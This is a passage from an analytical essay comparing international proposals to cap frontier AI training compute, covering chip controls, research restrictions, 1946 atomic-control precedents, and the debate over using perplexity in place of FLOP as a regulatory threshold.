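Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that nobody train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or run one faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at the speed limit would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training limit. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the computing used to train the large one. Otherwise a company could transfer the abilities of a model that exceeds the limit to a smaller one that stays within it.

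The United States would start by asking companies to pause any run that might exceed the cap, then require them to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Manufacturers would build controls into their chips so that large clusters needed regular permission to keep working. Next, the United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips would set up an agency like the IAEA. The agency would receive reports of computing use directly from the hardware and agree on limits with its members, which would make those limits legally binding in their own countries.

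Below the cap, the rules would depend on how many of three traits a system was strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could train a system strong in only one without registration or approval. A system strong in two would have to be registered, and one strong in all three would need advance approval of a safety and security plan. Aguirre argues that this would leave most of AI's benefits available. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4. Aguirre would also endorse putting all frontier development in a single international entity, but thinks this would need even more political will.

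The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would separately limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, because developers have released the weights of many powerful models and nobody can recall them.

The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not quickly carry out a banned run on unmonitored hardware.

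An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and its director could impose urgent changes for 30 days, but each council member could veto the body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to be present at the facility and approve each monitored training run in writing. Scher and colleagues take their precedents for this structure mainly from arms treaties signed after 1946. In 1946, Baruch tried to remove the great powers' veto over punishment, whereas this draft gives each council member a veto over everyday administration. That should make the agreement easier for both governments to accept, though either could block a change that the other thought urgent.

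Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the ban after years of demonstrated progress in making AI safe, and one condition might be a globally monitored development project.

| Proposal | Where the line falls | Who has authority above it | What stays free below it | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner:** Emery-Xu and colleagues | Transformative AI, no FLOP figure | One international body | Code and data analysis | The body may keep training methods secret |
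| **Owner:** Hausenloy and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | One consortium | Narrow AI and smaller models | Advanced research only in the consortium, which vets what it shares |
| **Licence:** Belfield | 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | National regulators under an international agency, possibly a US-led project | Smaller runs, without the extra scrutiny | The agency also promotes research |
| **Inspection:** AI Futures | Superintelligence, delayed until 2040 | States that join the deal | Gradual development by many companies | All public |
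| **Ban:** Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run | Nobody may cross it unless states raise the cap | Weak systems, with stricter rules as systems grow stronger | Bans some dangerous kinds of system, not research as such |
| **Ban:** Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, with approval needed from 10²² | US–China council and technical body | Smaller runs, small groups of chips, specialised AI | Restricted |

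The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. Belfield wants to cover only the few largest training runs, so the threshold rises as developers build bigger models. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a fifth of that threshold but twenty times the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in the year GPT-4 was released. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the best models of August 2025, because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Aguirre, Hausenloy and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues all expect that the threshold may have to fall as training methods improve.

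### Secret research or public research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because developers under a cap on computing could still look for better methods. Their draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods of training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

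Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. To check compliance, they would have officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default. But their draft goes much further than the Acheson–Lilienthal report of the same year, which restricted only research on explosives.

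In Plan A, by contrast, AI Futures wants research to be public so that nations can see what is happening and enforce the safeguards. Public research also helps other companies catch up, which makes it harder for a small group to gain sole control. It would also provide a warning similar to the "red light" of 1946, because if all legitimate research were public, a secret laboratory would be suspicious whatever it was working on. Under the Scher draft, some legitimate work would be confidential, so inspectors would have to find out what each closed laboratory was doing.

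The drawback of openness is that new methods would also reach people outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss an older version of the idea from the physicist Niels Bohr, who urged Roosevelt to share atomic secrets with the Soviet Union, hoping to create an open world without an arms race. They think such openness could be a mistake for AI, because one malicious person might do enormous damage with what it revealed. Plan A would give up control of knowledge, so it relies heavily on controlling computing centres.

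### Where governments stand

Governments have adopted some of these tools, mostly at the national level. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the United States, China, the European Union and Britain all had policies on frontier AI, and that 10²⁶ FLOP was becoming the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Aguirre notes that the United States later rescinded the 2023 order that contained its reporting rule, and that the EU's AI Act exempts military AI and does not prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe as a largely unilateral form of non-proliferation. Under these measures, companies and national governments still control frontier training.

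Most of the stricter proposals center on an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In 2026, AI Futures placed its agreement three years in the future and presented it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a deal to become harder if either country gains a large lead, because the country behind would have little to offer the leader for giving up its advantage. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, then adding the rest of their agreement in stages as political support grows.

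## Can a line between dangerous and ordinary AI be drawn and kept?

The 1946 consultants called an activity safe if its operators could not use it to help make a bomb even if they wanted to. This test is harder to apply to AI because the bomb was a single danger, while AI poses several. For example, people worry about weapons that AI could help design and about general-purpose systems that nobody can control. An activity that is harmless with respect to one of these dangers may still contribute to another.

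Emery-Xu and colleagues report that researchers at a small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. Scher and colleagues would leave drug discovery unrestricted because their concern is superintelligence, but some of it would count as dangerous by the 1946 test. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) concedes that controls on computing would miss small specialised models with dangerous abilities.

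The test works better for large general-purpose models, because quantity matters there as it did for plutonium. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared, would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Their owner could not use them to train a model of that size from scratch, whatever the intent. They are perhaps the closest AI counterpart to the radioactive tracers of 1946, though Scher and colleagues do not make that comparison. But the same chips can run a model someone else has trained, since running a model takes far less computing than training it. A small cluster is therefore safe only if its owner cannot get the weights of a dangerous model.

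Large data centres count as dangerous under the 1946 report's test, even if their owners only run models for customers. The report also counted an activity as dangerous if "subtle alterations" would make it so. If a data centre's chips have fast enough connections, switching from running models to training them may take little more than different software.

### Chips as uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making an AI model with enriching uranium:

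| Step | Uranium | AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Making the input** | Miners dig ore and mills concentrate it | Factories turn raw materials into chips | Chips give off no radiation |
| **Processing** | Plants enrich the uranium | Data centres train a model | Chips do the processing, and the material is data |
| **Product** | Uranium of low or high enrichment | A model below or above some level of capability | People can copy a model and use it for many more purposes |

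The comparison holds best for the size and cost of the work. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so the sites are hard to hide. A few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Sastry and colleagues think governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre with serial numbers, inspections and satellite images, much as they account for uranium.

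In a footnote, they add that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. This makes the comparison less reassuring, because a chip can be used for one model after another, while uranium fuel runs out. Unlike centrifuges, which have few uses, AI chips can be bought for ordinary business and later used to train a frontier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if advanced AI needs only the chips that national economies depend on, a system that restricts access to them will be "difficult or impossible" to construct.

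Inspection would also be harder for AI, because methods that detect radiation don't work on chips. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on matching radioactive emissions to the known properties of uranium and plutonium, and customs officers can use radiation to find smuggled material.

The most serious difference from atomic energy is that a model's weights can be copied, and the copy is a finished product. Instructions for a nuclear weapon are also easy to copy, but they have often not been enough for a country to build one, because it still needs the material and the plants. Sastry and colleagues write that someone with moderate expertise could use published weights without the computing needed for training. They conclude that controls must be in place before dangerous weights become widely available.

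### How long a compute threshold lasts

Training compute appeals to regulators because they can express it as a single number and check it against the hardware. But they want to limit capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after four years. The sixteen chips that would have needed 200 years could then do the work in about two and a half years. The real rate is uncertain and varies by field. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that the requirement for computer vision halved every six months. At that rate, the capability would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP after four years.

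Evidence from December 2026 suggests that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high to cover every frontier model. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

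*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. It singles out Plan A, which would make research public and rely on monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less computing than people thought, smaller unmonitored clusters could soon use the published methods. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some models that advanced the frontier.

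Progress may also be too uneven for a fixed schedule of reductions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

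This figure cannot replace the threefold rate in the example, because the loss falls with more computing as well as with better methods. The figure may also not last. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump was a one-off, but it would still have surprised a regulator who had set a threshold from the earlier trend.

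### Capability without a large training run

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets developers put some of a large model's abilities into a smaller one at much lower cost. Aguirre's rule counts the large model's compute as well, so inspectors would have to know where the smaller model's training data came from, which is much harder to establish than how many chips a company owns.

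Developers can also get more from a model by using more computing when they run it, which is called inference, for instance by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers expanded inference and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. These changes came together, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A limit on training compute would cover reinforcement learning if regulators counted it, but it would not cover inference.

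Finally, developers can train on fewer chips for longer, or spread the work over several sites. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that both complicate monitoring. Developers usually keep chips together because communication between distant sites is inefficient. Better methods for distributed training would reduce that inefficiency, which is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on them.

Defenders of thresholds can answer some of these problems. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, lowering thresholds that have become too loose and relaxing controls on items that anyone can already buy. Their model is an American law that requires officials to review the list of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years. They would also exempt small-scale computing, though they accept that progress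 will eventually give exempt machines risky capabilities. On this view, a threshold only delays the spread of a capability, and society should use the delay to build defences.

Limits on cluster size help against slow or scattered training because they apply to the equipment before anyone uses it. They also restrict large-scale inference. But the sixteen-chip limit shows how quickly better methods could make any fixed limit less effective.

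Capability tests measure the danger more directly and would also cover distilled models and heavy inference. But the developer has usually trained the model by the time it fails the test, and someone may already have copied the weights. Abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

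### What could play the part of denaturing?

In 1946, denaturing was supposed to let nations hold useful fuel that would take one to three years to turn into bomb material. An AI counterpart would let people use chips or models freely while making dangerous uses slow to achieve. Candidates for this role can be judged against that one-to-three-year delay, although the times given below are rough estimates.

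The closest candidate is a chip that works well alone or in a small group but cannot exchange data fast enough for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on the connections between chips as one way to enforce a compute cap. The time needed to undo such a limit depends on how manufacturers build it. If the chip physically lacks the necessary connections, its owner would probably have to obtain different chips, and a country without access to advanced factories might need years to make them. If the limit is only a software setting, one successful bypass could spread to every chip of that type within days. With either kind of limit, the chip's owner could still run a stolen model.

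Developers could instead leave hazardous knowledge, such as methods for making viruses more dangerous, out of a model's training data. Anyone with the weights could try to restore it by training the model further on the missing texts. In about ten weeks, sixteen H100s could reach the limit that Scher and colleagues set for further training, and restoring a single subject might take much less time. A user could also give the model the missing texts to read. This method might stop a casual user, but it would therefore delay a capable group by weeks at most. It offers hardly any protection against a system that is dangerous because of its general ability.

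A third approach is for the owner to keep the weights and let people use the model only over the internet. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss this as a way to keep advanced AI away from malicious users and rival states. It is closer to the Atomic Development Authority's plan to lease fuel than to denaturing. The owner can cut off a customer at once, and the customer never holds anything that could be altered. But all the protection depends on keeping the weights secure, because a thief would immediately have the complete model.

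Of these methods, only chips with a physical limit on their connections might offer what the consultants hoped to get from denatured fuel. Even that limit could prove a weaker safeguard than its designers expect, as denatured plutonium did.

Ordinary AI also depends on frontier AI, much as the reactors classed as safe in 1946 depended on fuel from dangerous plants. Companies build products on frontier models or distil smaller models from them. Unlike atomic power, AI needs no fixed ratio of dangerous to safe activity, because a developer can train a model once and run many copies. A single international facility could supply a large ordinary industry if it shared its models in a form that users could not easily misuse. Under a ban on frontier AI, ordinary products could still improve, but they would have to build on models below the line.

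### The dispute over perplexity

If training compute is a poor guide to capability, regulators could measure the model itself. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees modern AI mainly as the result of training ever better predictors of text.

To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model text that it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

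loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(fragment), and perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of fragments and the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

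Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure: it can reflect gains from more efficient training even when the FLOP count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point and considers perplexity much better than compute alone.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it measures only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In an example the Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss,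 about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

A measure of pretraining can miss much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years separate them. A limit on such a measure, set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023, would have done little to prevent the progress OpenAI made in those years through reasoning and later training.

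In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a limit would still allow. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and related their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if companies respond to a cap by putting more effort into whatever it does not cover.

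Perplexity can also mislead in the other direction, since a sharp fall in perplexity need not bring an equally sharp rise in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's attempt to explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indexes did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

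Developers might also evade a limit by making a model's perplexity artificially high. Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z because it gives every fragment containing that letter a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would notice such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. Even without such tricks, scores are hard to compare because companies split text into fragments differently, and OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code. To compare models, an outside body would need access to them and a common test text that no developer had seen.

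### Bright lines and fine ones

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that simple lines are easier to police than fine ones. Inspectors who must separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing will take longer to find a violation than inspectors who enforce a ban on all computing above a certain speed. The delay matters because other states need time to stop a violation before it changes the balance of power.

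By this standard, cluster size is a better basis for a legal limit than perplexity. Inspectors can count chips and examine their connections without seeing the model. To check total training compute, they also need reliable records of how long a run lasted and which work belonged to it. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model, a company's most valuable secret, and agreement on how to test it.

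Westover and Sheffield (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* about limits on the computing that companies use to improve AI. The simplest rule would count all of a company's work towards the limit. They prefer some exceptions, so that companies could use the rest of their computing for safety research and outsiders could keep access to models. But companies would have a reason to relabel their work to fit the exceptions. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and would drop exceptions that proved too hard to judge.

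A bright line restricts ordinary activity along with dangerous activity, and it restricts more ordinary activity whenever regulators lower the threshold. Perplexity and capability tests could help them decide when to lower it, even if neither is suitable as the legal limit. Each reduction would restrict data centres that companies had already built for ordinary business, a problem the 1946 consultants foresaw for atomic plants.
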